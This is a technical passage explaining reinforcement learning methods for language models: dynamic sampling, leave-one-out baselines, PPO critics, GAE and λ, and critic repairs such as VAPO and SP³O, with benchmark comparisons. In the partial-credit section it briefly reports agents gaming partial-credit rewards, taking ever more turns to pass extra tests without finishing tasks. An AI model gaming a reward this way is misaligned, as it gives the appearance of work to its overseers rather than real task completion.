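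DAPO draws new prompts instead, which removes the extra weight. A prompt with $p=0.01$ stays in the batch only 7.7% of the time, which exactly offsets the factor of 13. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.01 and half have 0.5, every prompt's expected gradient grows by the same factor of 1.87. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, filtering after generation only rescales GRPO's expected update.

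Including the discarded groups in the batch would only scale the gradient by a constant. Dynamic sampling therefore amounts to enlarging the batch until it contains a fixed number of useful groups, without computing gradients for the rest.

In a third procedure, some systems keep sampling responses to a prompt until they have both a correct and an incorrect one. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes 10.1 responses on average when $p=0.1$. The group size then depends on the rewards, so the proof that the estimator is unbiased no longer applies. At $p=0.01$, the ordinary leave-one-out formula would overestimate the gradient by a factor of about four.

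### Benefits and costs of dynamic sampling

Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Adding dynamic sampling to their other changes raised its AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. They also found that total training time barely changed, because the model needed fewer updates and a few very long responses accounted for most of the time in each round of generation.

Later tests of dynamic sampling found smaller gains. Averaging over three seeds, Ellison and colleagues found that it raised mathematics accuracy from 37.7% to 38.5% for the smaller model and from 48.1% to 48.7% for the larger one. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, it reached 45.9%, between GRPO with four responses (45.3%) and GRPO with eight (46.1%), which is roughly what a method that enlarges the batch should achieve.

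The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. In Okonkwo and colleagues' experiments, dynamic sampling generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many responses as GRPO for the same number of updates. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and samples 16 responses to each. Xu and Ding warn that papers usually report only the learning steps, though there can be about five times as many sampling steps.

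*Prism-GRPO* (2026) gives the expected number of responses per mixed group as $k/(1-p^k-(1-p)^k)$. At $p=0.01$, this is 104 for groups of eight, 108 for groups of 16 and 135 for groups of 64. Changing the group size can't remove the need for many responses, because finding a correct one takes about $1/p$ responses whatever the group size.

With dynamic sampling, uniform groups no longer waste updates, but the policy still learns nothing from a prompt it never solves, because the sampler discards that prompt every time. *What Broke & Why* calls uniform groups a "solved problem" once dynamic sampling is in place, which is true only of the wasted updates.

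### Does filtering weaken rare successes?

Two papers argue that keeping only mixed groups distorts the advantages. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, compare average advantages before and after filtering. At $p=0.1$ and $k=8$, filtering multiplies the average penalty for a wrong response by 1.92 and barely changes the average advantage of a correct one. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid the observed errors instead of learning from its rare successes.

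This conclusion doesn't follow, because the average penalty rises only when wrong responses with zero advantage are discarded. The advantages within each kept group don't change, so the positive and negative ones still sum to zero. To compensate for the supposed imbalance, Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half the group is correct. This beat GRPO and DAPO by about 5% on average, which supports giving rare successes extra weight but doesn't show that filtering had weakened them.

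Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find that correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage in mixed groups. Their analysis uses the full group mean, as Dr. GRPO does. With the leave-one-out mean, the average advantage of a correct response in a mixed group is

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^{k-1}}$$

An exact baseline would give an advantage of $1-p$, so RLOO's advantage is, if anything, slightly too large. Yang and colleagues also note that the group mean is unbiased when the average includes uniform groups.

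### Can a critic learn from failures alone?

A critic can produce nonzero advantages even if every response fails, but whether the policy learns anything from them depends on λ. This parameter sets how much the critic's later predictions replace the observed reward.

With λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token. A failed response has zero reward, so the advantage is the negative of the prediction. Like any baseline, the prediction does not change the expected gradient, which is the same as RLOO's and is zero if the policy can't solve the prompt. On such a prompt, the individual updates are nonzero, unlike RLOO's, but they are pure noise.

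With λ below 1, the critic can pass on what it learned from other prompts. Suppose the policy solves the primes problem only 1% of the time because it usually adds the numbers incorrectly. The critic predicts 0.01 at the start, 0.05 after a correct list of primes, and 0 after a wrong sum. If the response fails, these are the advantages, with the list and the sum each treated as a single step:

| | Correct list | Wrong sum |
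|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| λ = 0 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

At λ = 0, the policy learns to write the correct list more often even when every response in a group failed, whereas RLOO would learn nothing from that group.

This works only if the critic correctly predicts that the list helps, which it has to learn from successful answers. If the policy never solves any prompt, the critic learns to predict zero everywhere and all the advantages go to zero. Even if the policy solves other prompts, an accurate critic would predict zero throughout any response to a prompt that the current policy has no chance of solving, so any signal there comes from predictions that are too high. Such errors might reward real progress towards a solution or text that merely resembles successful answers.

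*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the average advantages a trained critic produced for failed responses of more than 20,000 tokens, with rewards of 1 and −1 and λ close to 1. They stayed near zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. The critic had learned to predict failure on hard prompts, so long failures there had little effect on average. Advantages that average near zero could still differ between tokens in useful ways, so the measurement doesn't rule out the benefit in the example.

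### More responses for hard prompts

Within the leave-one-out approach, the obvious remedy is to sample more responses to hard prompts. Minimizing gradient noise leads to the opposite advice. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, model the variance of RLOO's gradient for a prompt as proportional to $p(1-p)/(k-1)$. For a fixed total number of responses, the sum over prompts is smallest when

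$$k-1\;\propto\;\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

VIP predicts each prompt's success rate, $p$, from earlier results and the similarity between prompts. It fixes the group sizes before sampling, so they don't depend on the new rewards. A prompt with a predicted $p=0.5$ then gets about five times as many responses beyond the first as one with $p=0.01$.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VIP on RLOO itself, with an average of eight responses per prompt. VIP raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 3.4% to 9.7% on AIME 2024 and from 2.3% to 6.4% on AIME 2025. Giving more responses to prompts with low success rates instead raised it to only 6.8% and 3.3%. However, the plain RLOO run may have gone badly, since Dr. GRPO, whose advantages differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor, reached 7.9% and 7.6% without VIP. For a 7-billion-parameter model, VIP raised RLOO's accuracy from 18% to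 20% on AIME 2024 and left it at 11% on AIME 2025.

Sampling extra responses for hard prompts makes more sense if progress on those prompts is worth more. Xiong and colleagues build this into the objective by moving it from the average of $p$ towards the average of $\log p$, under which raising $p$ from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Their most accurate variant keeps sampling responses to a prompt until it has enough correct and wrong ones, up to a limit of 32. It then trains on four of them, balanced between correct and wrong where possible, and computes the baseline from all the sampled responses.

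On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this variant averaged 47.6%, against 45.3% for GRPO with four responses and 47.3% for GRPO with 16. It generated fewer responses than GRPO with 16, but each update took 2.8 times as long as GRPO with four. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6% and updates took 1.6 times as long. Xiong and colleagues also observed that the number of responses rose again late in training, when wrong answers had become rare.

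*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses less compute. The method first samples a few responses to each prompt, then generates the rest only for promising prompts. It keeps hard prompts with an occasional correct response and drops nearly solved ones. The first few responses can still miss a rare correct one, so the method may drop a prompt it would otherwise have kept.

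### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Selecting prompts in advance avoids generating responses that the software then discards. Ellison and colleagues first train a copy of the model briefly on 512 prompts and compare every prompt's success rate before and after. They favour prompts that the copy has begun to solve but doesn't yet solve reliably. A prompt that rises from 5% to 20% gets a much higher score than one that rises from 55% to 92%, because the second will soon produce uniform groups.

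With GRPO, this raised accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5% on the smaller model and from 48.1% to 49.7% on the larger one, more than twice the gain from dynamic sampling. Using both methods gave 40.1% and 50.2%. The preparation required 14.7% as many responses as the main mathematics run. Shen and colleagues avoid a preparatory run by combining the critic's prediction for each prompt with past results to favour prompts of medium difficulty. This reduced the number of responses that dynamic sampling discarded.

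### Partial credit

Selection can't create a signal on tasks that the policy never completes, but a reward that gives partial credit can. If one failed program passes three tests and another passes seven, their rewards differ and RLOO can learn from the pair. RLOO then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected partial credit, which may differ from the success rate.

*T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) used partial credit to train a 122-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a Linux terminal. The reward was the number of tests passed, divided by 20. A run with 0/1 rewards peaked at 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the 49.4% of a model trained only on demonstrations. The partial-credit run reached 64.0%, but it started from that stronger model and used different tasks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward. Both runs used a critic. The partial-credit run used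 λ = 1 and only one response per task, so the benefit of the finer reward didn't depend on bootstrapping.

Partial credit also gives agents new ways to score well without finishing the task. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, agents took more and more turns to pass additional tests. The larger model's runs roughly doubled in length and then levelled off.

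## How PPO's critic estimates advantages

PPO uses the changes in its critic's predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token, whereas all tokens in an RLOO response share the same advantage.

### The network and its training target

The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a value head in place of the last layer. The value head outputs a single number instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The network reads text from left to right, so one pass over a finished response yields a prediction for every prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written up to some point). Below, $\hat V_t$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, and $V_t$ is the true value.

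The simplest training target is the final reward, at every prefix:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_t\big(\hat V_t-R\big)^2$$

If a response to the primes problem reaches 77, the critic's target is 1 for every prefix of that response, even one that contains a mistake the policy later corrects. Similar prefixes in other responses lead to a reward of 0. Predicting the average of these targets minimizes the squared error, so the critic learns a probability of success. For 0/1 rewards, Venkatraman and colleagues use a classification loss instead, which worked slightly better than squared error in their early experiments.

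If the reward includes a KL penalty, the software usually subtracts part of it at each token. The critic then predicts the final score minus the penalties still to come, as Lambert explains.

### Memory and computation

A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory that training needs, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The critic adds its own parameters, gradients and optimizer state.

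*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) estimates how much computation the critic adds. Running a network over a batch takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a training update takes about six. After generation, the policy needs one run to record the probabilities of the sampled tokens and one update. The critic also needs one run, to make its predictions, and one update, so it doubles the computation outside generation.

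In the paper's measurements, the critic's update took 151 seconds of a 582-second training step. Skipping it shortened the step to 421 seconds and reduced peak memory from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per GPU. The runs that skipped the update still used a fixed critic for predictions, so removing the critic entirely would save more.

Venkatraman and colleagues used two extra eight-GPU machines for the critic, one to train it and one to serve its predictions. Their runs with a group baseline needed two to four machines in total, and their runs with a critic needed four to six. However, *HiPER* (2026), which trains agents on simulated household tasks, found that a critic moderately smaller than the policy remained competitive.

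### From predictions to advantages

The one-step prediction error $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction when the policy writes token $t$. At the last token, the observed reward takes the place of the next prediction:

$$\delta_t=\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t\quad(t<T),\qquad \delta_T=R-\hat V_T$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards and multiplies each later one by another factor of λ:

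$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-t}\delta_T$$

The original formula also contains a discount factor γ, which gives less weight to later rewards. Language model training usually sets γ to 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that a lower γ would bias the gradient even with a perfect critic.

Suppose the policy now solves the primes problem half the time, and one successful response has three steps. It lists the primes but includes 9, then notices the mistake and removes 9, then adds the numbers correctly. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first step, 0.2 before the second and 0.9 before the third. Treating each step as a single token gives these advantages:

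| Step | Prediction before it | Prediction error | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 | Leave-one-out, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Removes 9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Adds correctly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The calculation runs backwards from the last step. At λ = 0.5, the last step has an advantage of 0.1, the second has $0.7+0.5\times0.1=0.75$, and the first has $-0.3+0.5\times0.75=0.075$.

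At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R-\hat V_t$. At λ = 0, each step gets only its own prediction error. The three errors sum to 0.5, the same as the leave-one-out advantage. Setting λ to 0 therefore divides the response's advantage among its steps, whereas RLOO gives the full amount to every step. *ProbePO* (2026), which estimates token-level credit without a critic, likewise defines credit as the change in value from one prefix to the next.

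Both λ = 1 and RLOO give the mistaken list a positive advantage in this response because the response succeeded, but on average they discourage it. If the critic's 0.2 is accurate, four out of five responses that include 9 fail, and the average advantage of including it is $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times(-0.5)=-0.3$ under both methods. With λ = 0, the advantage is −0.3 even from a single response, provided the critic has learned that including 9 is a mistake.

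### Where bias enters

Writing GAE in terms of the predictions themselves shows where the critic's errors can bias the gradient:

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{m-1}\hat V_{t+m}\;+\;\lambda^{T-t}R\;-\;\hat V_t$$

The last term, $\hat V_t$, depends only on the text before token $t$, so it drops out of the expected gradient like any other baseline. The predictions in the sum come after token $t$ and depend on it, so their errors can bias the gradient. At λ = 1 their weight is zero, so the policy gradient is unbiased even with a poor critic.

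When λ is below 1, the gradient is still unbiased if the critic is exact, because the critic's later values have the same average as the reward. Critic errors bias the gradient when they differ between the possible next tokens. If the critic overestimates every continuation by 0.1, the error acts like a constant baseline and adds no bias.

The exception is when one of the possible tokens ends the response. PPO evaluates that token using the actual reward and the others partly using the critic's inflated predictions. A critic that predicts too high a reward everywhere therefore biases the advantage estimates towards continuing the response.

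A small example shows how much damage the errors can do. Suppose a response has two steps, and the policy first chooses between two methods with equal probability. Method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 40%, but the critic predicts 0.45 after A and 0.55 after B. In a one-parameter model with score functions of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the expected gradients for this choice are:

| λ | Expected gradient |
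|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (the true gradient) |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| 0 | −0.025 |

At λ = 0, training makes the worse method more likely, and a larger batch only makes this outcome more certain.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested different values of λ by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% reward on such a small set. With the update rule the paper adopted, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. The next section describes how this paper and others made lower values work.

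Bootstrapping can also affect the critic's own training. Many implementations train the critic to predict $\hat A_t+\hat V_t$, which equals the final reward only at λ = 1. At lower values, this target includes the critic's earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues found that a critic could then match its target almost perfectly while policy training remained unstable. Training became more stable when they set λ to 1 for the critic's target and kept it at 0.99 for the policy's advantages.

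### Keeping the baseline independent of the token

The guarantee at λ = 1 holds only if $\hat V_t$ does not depend on token $t$ or anything after it. An indexing error that subtracts the prediction made *after* token $t$ breaks this condition. If the critic is accurate, that prediction already includes the token's effect, so the expected gradient is zero.

Training the critic on a response before it judges that response causes a similar problem, because the critic's prediction may then reflect the response's own reward. Wei and colleagues avoid this in their control tasks by computing the advantages before they update the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues add a response to the critic's training data only after computing its advantages.

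The critic may use information that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference answer, as long as that information is independent of the sampled token, given the preceding text. The response's own reward and later feedback from a tool don't meet this condition.

### Why later predictions reduce noise

A group mean estimates the chance of success once, at the prompt. By the time the policy has removed 9 in the example, success is 90% likely, but the leave-one-out baseline is still around 0.5. For the tokens that follow, the two baselines give:

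| Baseline | Advantage if correct (90%) | Advantage if wrong (10%) | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, from the prompt | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, from the critic | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |

With the prompt's baseline, these tokens have an average advantage of 0.4 because earlier tokens had already raised the expected reward. This 0.4 only adds noise, since it doesn't help the policy learn which token to choose next.

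For 0/1 rewards, the general result follows from the law of total variance. With the exact prompt value $p$ as the baseline, the expected squared advantage is $p(1-p)$ at every token. With the exact value at each prefix, it is

$$\mathbb E\big[(R-V_t)^2\big]=p(1-p)-\mathrm{Var}(V_t)$$

where the variance is over responses to the same prompt. The critic therefore helps most once the responses have separated into likely successes and likely failures. At the first token, $V_t=p$ for every response, and the critic has no advantage over an exact prompt baseline. As with the earlier baseline calculations, a smaller squared advantage means less gradient noise if the length of the score function is unrelated to the reward.

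Bootstrapping with an exact critic would reduce the noise much further. At λ = 0, the advantages are successive changes in the true value. These changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares sum to $p(1-p)$ over the whole response. A shared prompt baseline gives $p(1-p)$ at each of the $T$ tokens, so its total is $T$ times as large, and $T$ can be several thousand. This difference explains the appeal of bootstrapping despite its bias.

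Real critics capture only part of this benefit. A common measure of their accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-\hat V_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

In Wei and colleagues' training run on mathematics problems, an ordinary critic explained only 53% of the variance in returns at the last token, when the answer was already complete. To do better, it would have to determine whether the answer was correct. A critic that was also given the reference answer and a solution explained 97%.

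Explained variance can overstate how much a critic improves on RLOO, because it includes variance from differences in prompt difficulty, which the leave-one-out mean also captures. A critic could score well by predicting lower rewards for harder prompts, even if its estimates don't drop when a response goes wrong. *TPPO* (2026) reports that standard PPO critics fail to track how the value changes during a response.

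### One response per prompt

Because a critic needs only one response per prompt, all $N$ responses in a batch can come from different prompts. The error formula from the section on noise gives an idea of the benefit. If the baseline is the exact prompt value and each prompt has one response, the expected squared error of the gradient is $(c_1+c_2)/N$, because estimating the baseline adds no error and the variation between prompts is averaged over more prompts.

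If $c_2$ equals $c_3$, which is close to what Gong and colleagues measured, this error would be about 40% lower than RLOO's on base conversion and 10% lower on GSM8K, even with RLOO at its best group size. These figures assume a perfect prediction at the prompt and exclude any gain from later predictions.

Because PPO doesn't need a group of responses to each prompt, it doesn't have to wait for the slowest one. Bootstrapping also lets it train before any response is finished. The original version of PPO runs the policy for a fixed number of steps and uses the critic's last prediction in place of the rewards still to come. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes T-PPO, a language model version that trains on partial responses in this way and runs up to 2.5 times faster. RLOO can't train on partial responses when the only reward comes at the end.

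### The critic is separate from the update rule

PPO's clipped objective for one token is

$$\min\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and $\epsilon$ is the clipping margin. The advantage $\hat A_t$ can come from a critic or from a group of responses, which gives four combinations:

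| Source of advantages | Plain gradient step | Clipped update |
|---|---|---|
| Other responses in the group | original RLOO | RLOO in libraries such as OpenRLHF |
| Critic | REINFORCE with a learned baseline, or actor-critic if it bootstraps | standard PPO |

The two columns are the same when a run takes only one gradient step per batch of fresh responses, but Lambert notes that practice varies. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch. The Tülu 3 family of open models was trained with four PPO update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

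Wei and colleagues isolate the critic's effect by using the same update rule for both sources of advantages. The rule drops tokens whose ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. In their control tasks, the policy takes one step on fresh data and the rule never drops a token, so the method they call "PPO" there uses a critic but no clipping.

Instead of PPO's clipping, Qi and colleagues use a rule called DPPO with both their critic and Dr. GRPO. PPO's 20% margin lets a token's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.001 to 0.0012. DPPO allows the same absolute change in both cases. In their test on 1,460 problems, with the same critic design and λ = 1, training collapsed under PPO's clipping but remained stable under DPPO. So when a PPO run fails, the cause may be the clipping rather than the critic.

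## Why critics fail on long answers and how they have been repaired

From 2024 onwards, researchers training models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning traced several PPO failures to the critic rather than to clipping, and found ways to fix them. Some of their experiments compare the repaired critic with a group baseline, but others compare it only with an older critic, which doesn't show whether a critic is worth using.

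### Checking a critic against repeated continuations

Researchers can check a language model's critic directly by cutting a response off at some point and sampling many continuations from the policy. The fraction of continuations that succeed is an estimate of the true value at that point.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, ran this check on a 7-billion-parameter model that PPO was training on the MATH dataset. They split responses into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations from each, which gives an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.03. The share of critic predictions within 0.05 of this estimate started low and rose to 65% during training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors were also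 larger towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorizes openings, which resemble its training data, and can't generalize to the more varied text that follows.

Yet these critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, which can come largely from recognizing hard prompts.

VinePPO has no critic. It estimates the value at the start of each reasoning step by sampling nine continuations and averaging their rewards. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. In one example, the model had to find $g(4)$ given $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$, but it set $x=4$ instead of $f(x)=4$. That step got an advantage of −0.6, and every other step got zero.

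This is the λ = 0 advantage, with sampled values in place of the critic's predictions. The sampled values are noisy, but they don't bias the gradient because they come from fresh continuations by the current policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes the minor caveat that giving the text back to the model may not reproduce the exact state it was in during the original generation.

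VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods trained on the same number of responses, but VinePPO also sampled extra continuations. These raised the time per training step from 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger one. On MATH, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. So accurate values within a response can beat a group baseline, though VinePPO estimated these values from the continuations rather than with a trained critic.

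The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Evaluating more points requires more extra continuations, and longer responses make each continuation longer. For reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, a good critic would take far less compute than sampling these continuations.

### The final reward fades

GAE multiplies the final reward by another factor of λ for every token between that token and the end. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the weight of the reward is $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, or 0.6%, after 100 tokens. After 1,000 tokens it is zero for all practical purposes, and the advantage consists entirely of the critic's predictions. According to Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, the default comes from simulated robotics and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. (CoT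 stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

The same fading also harms the critic when it is trained to predict the bootstrapped target $\hat A_t+\hat V_t$. For a token 100 tokens before the end, 99.4% of the weight in that target is on the critic's own earlier predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the critic learns to repeat the error. Information about the real reward reaches the early tokens only indirectly, over many updates.

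Yuan and colleagues use two values of λ. The critic gets λ = 1, so its target at every token is simply the observed reward, while the policy keeps a lower value. Their reasoning is that a regression averages out noise in its targets, whereas noise in the advantages goes straight into the policy update. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a context of about 8,000 tokens and, keeping the critic at λ = 1, varied the policy's value:

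| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The paper also argues that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true only of the prediction made before a token. When the policy's λ is below 1, later predictions also enter the advantage, and they can bias the gradient. The table suggests that here the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

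### A critic that starts out wrong

Developers who trained models on human preferences often initialized the critic from the reward model, since both networks turn text into a single number. But a reward model learns to score finished responses, and Yuan and colleagues found that it gives unfinished text a low score, which rises as the response nears completion. A critic initialized from it therefore predicts rising values even when the chance of success hasn't changed.

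GAE credits every rise in the critic's predictions to the token that came before it. If the predictions rise by 0.001 per token, then at λ = 0.95 a token far from the end gets a false advantage of about $0.001/(1-0.95)=0.02$, and the last few tokens get less. Yuan and colleagues observed this pattern and think it caused responses to become much shorter and accuracy to fall as soon as training began. Responses also tend to get shorter when the critic underestimates unfinished ones, as described in the previous section, because ending a response then looks better than continuing it.

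The repair is to train the critic before the policy. The policy stays fixed and generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their rewards with λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues saw the critic's loss fall quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly. They interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was highest with 100 steps of critic pretraining, at 30.1%, compared with 20.6% with 50 steps and 25.1% with 150.

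The full method, VC-PPO, combines pretraining with the two values of λ. With the 8,000-token context, it reached 41.9% on AIME, compared with 35.8% for GRPO, which uses a group baseline, and 5.6% for ordinary PPO. With twice the context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The lead over GRPO didn't extend beyond mathematics, which made up most of the training data. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (49.4% to 48.8%), and the two scored almost the same on programming contests.

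### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same group at ByteDance, therefore set the policy's λ separately for each response of length $T$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

The weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)=\alpha T$, so an advantage looks ahead over a fixed fraction of the response, where a fixed λ of 0.95 always looks about 20 tokens ahead. The weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. Two later methods described below use the same formula with different settings, and the difference is large:

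| Setting | λ at 1,000 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of the reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.0000002% |
| BPCO, α = 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 8% |
| S3AC, α = 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 51% |

With VAPO's setting, the observed reward has a real influence only on roughly the last tenth of a response. The earlier tokens still depend on the critic's predictions, as they do with a fixed λ. The formula lets them depend on predictions hundreds of tokens later, by which time more of the reasoning is done. VAPO thus needs an accurate critic, and its ablations agree. Each row below the first three removes one component from the full method, again on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

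| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |
| without critic pretraining | 11% |
| without separate λ for critic and policy | 33% |
| without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| without a wider upper clipping margin | 46% |
| without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| without an extra loss that imitates correct responses | 54% |
| with one response to each of 8,192 prompts, not 16 to each of 512 | 55% |

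VAPO, which uses a critic, beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses a group baseline, by ten points. The critic doesn't account for the whole lead. Both methods use the wider clipping margin and equal token weights, but only VAPO has the imitation loss, which is unrelated to the critic. Without that loss, VAPO's lead shrinks to four points. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60% to 61%, so chance in VAPO's training probably doesn't explain the remaining four points.

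### Giving up bootstrapping altogether

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used a simpler fix, PPO with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. With this setting, the reward can't fade over a long answer, and a bad critic can't bias the gradient. They started the critic from the base language model with a random value head. In their comparison, the training reward rose quickly to about 0.8 at λ = 1 and stayed there. At λ = 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable.

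This result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose policy did much worse at λ = 1 than at 0.95. One likely reason is that they had pretrained their critic, so its predictions were good enough to bootstrap from. Batch size may also explain the difference. Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and took a single policy step on all 8,192, which averages out much of the noise that λ = 1 adds. Kazemnejad and colleagues also settled on λ = 1 after searching values from 0.95 to 1 for their PPO runs on short responses.

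The 32-billion-parameter version scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47.0% for the same base model trained with GRPO, and the new run needed a tenth as many training steps. But the training data differed, and Hu and colleagues didn't run a group baseline themselves. The result shows that PPO with an ordinary critic can roughly match a published group-baseline score, but not that the critic did better than the mean of those 64 responses would have.

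### Predictions that stay flat while the true value changes

Even with λ = 1 and no bad initialization, a critic can miss most of the changes in value within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in training, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true value often jumped or dropped sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each response.

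The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a small game where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the true value of every square is known. With the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

Li and colleagues give two explanations. The first starts from the critic's loss. With λ = 1, every position in a response has the same target $R$, so the loss for one response splits into two parts, where $\bar V$ is the average prediction over the response:

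$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat V_t-\bar V)^2$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response, and minimizing the loss reduces it. In the previous section's example, the critic predicted 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 for a response that succeeded. Its loss is 0.30, of which 0.08 is the variance term. A critic that predicted the average, 0.53, at all three steps would have a loss of 0.22.

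The identity is correct, but it doesn't prove that training flattens the predictions, because other responses contain similar text and end differently. If four out of five responses that include 9 in the list of primes fail, a prediction of 0.2 after that mistake has an average squared error of 0.16, and a prediction of 0.5 has 0.25. Over many responses, a critic therefore lowers its loss by dropping its prediction after the mistake. The variance term can keep it from doing so when it has trained on too few responses to learn the difference, which is usual with long reasoning.

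The second explanation is that neighbouring tokens produce nearly the same gradient. Two prefixes that differ by one token are almost identical inputs to the critic, and they share a target. Li and colleagues measured the similarity between gradients and found that it decreased with the distance between the positions. A response of 8,000 tokens therefore pushes thousands of predictions in the same direction, which makes it harder for the critic to keep them distinct.

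### Training the critic at three positions

Their repair, SP³O, computes the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and nothing else in PPO changes. On seven mathematics benchmarks and six tests of general reasoning, the average scores were:

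| Method | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model | General reasoning, 4B model | General reasoning, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6% | 48.5% | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 47.9% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| SP³O | 45.6% | 50.5% | 59.3% | 66.4% |

SP³O beat both the older critic and the group baseline at both model sizes. Its lead was much larger on the smaller model, where ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO.

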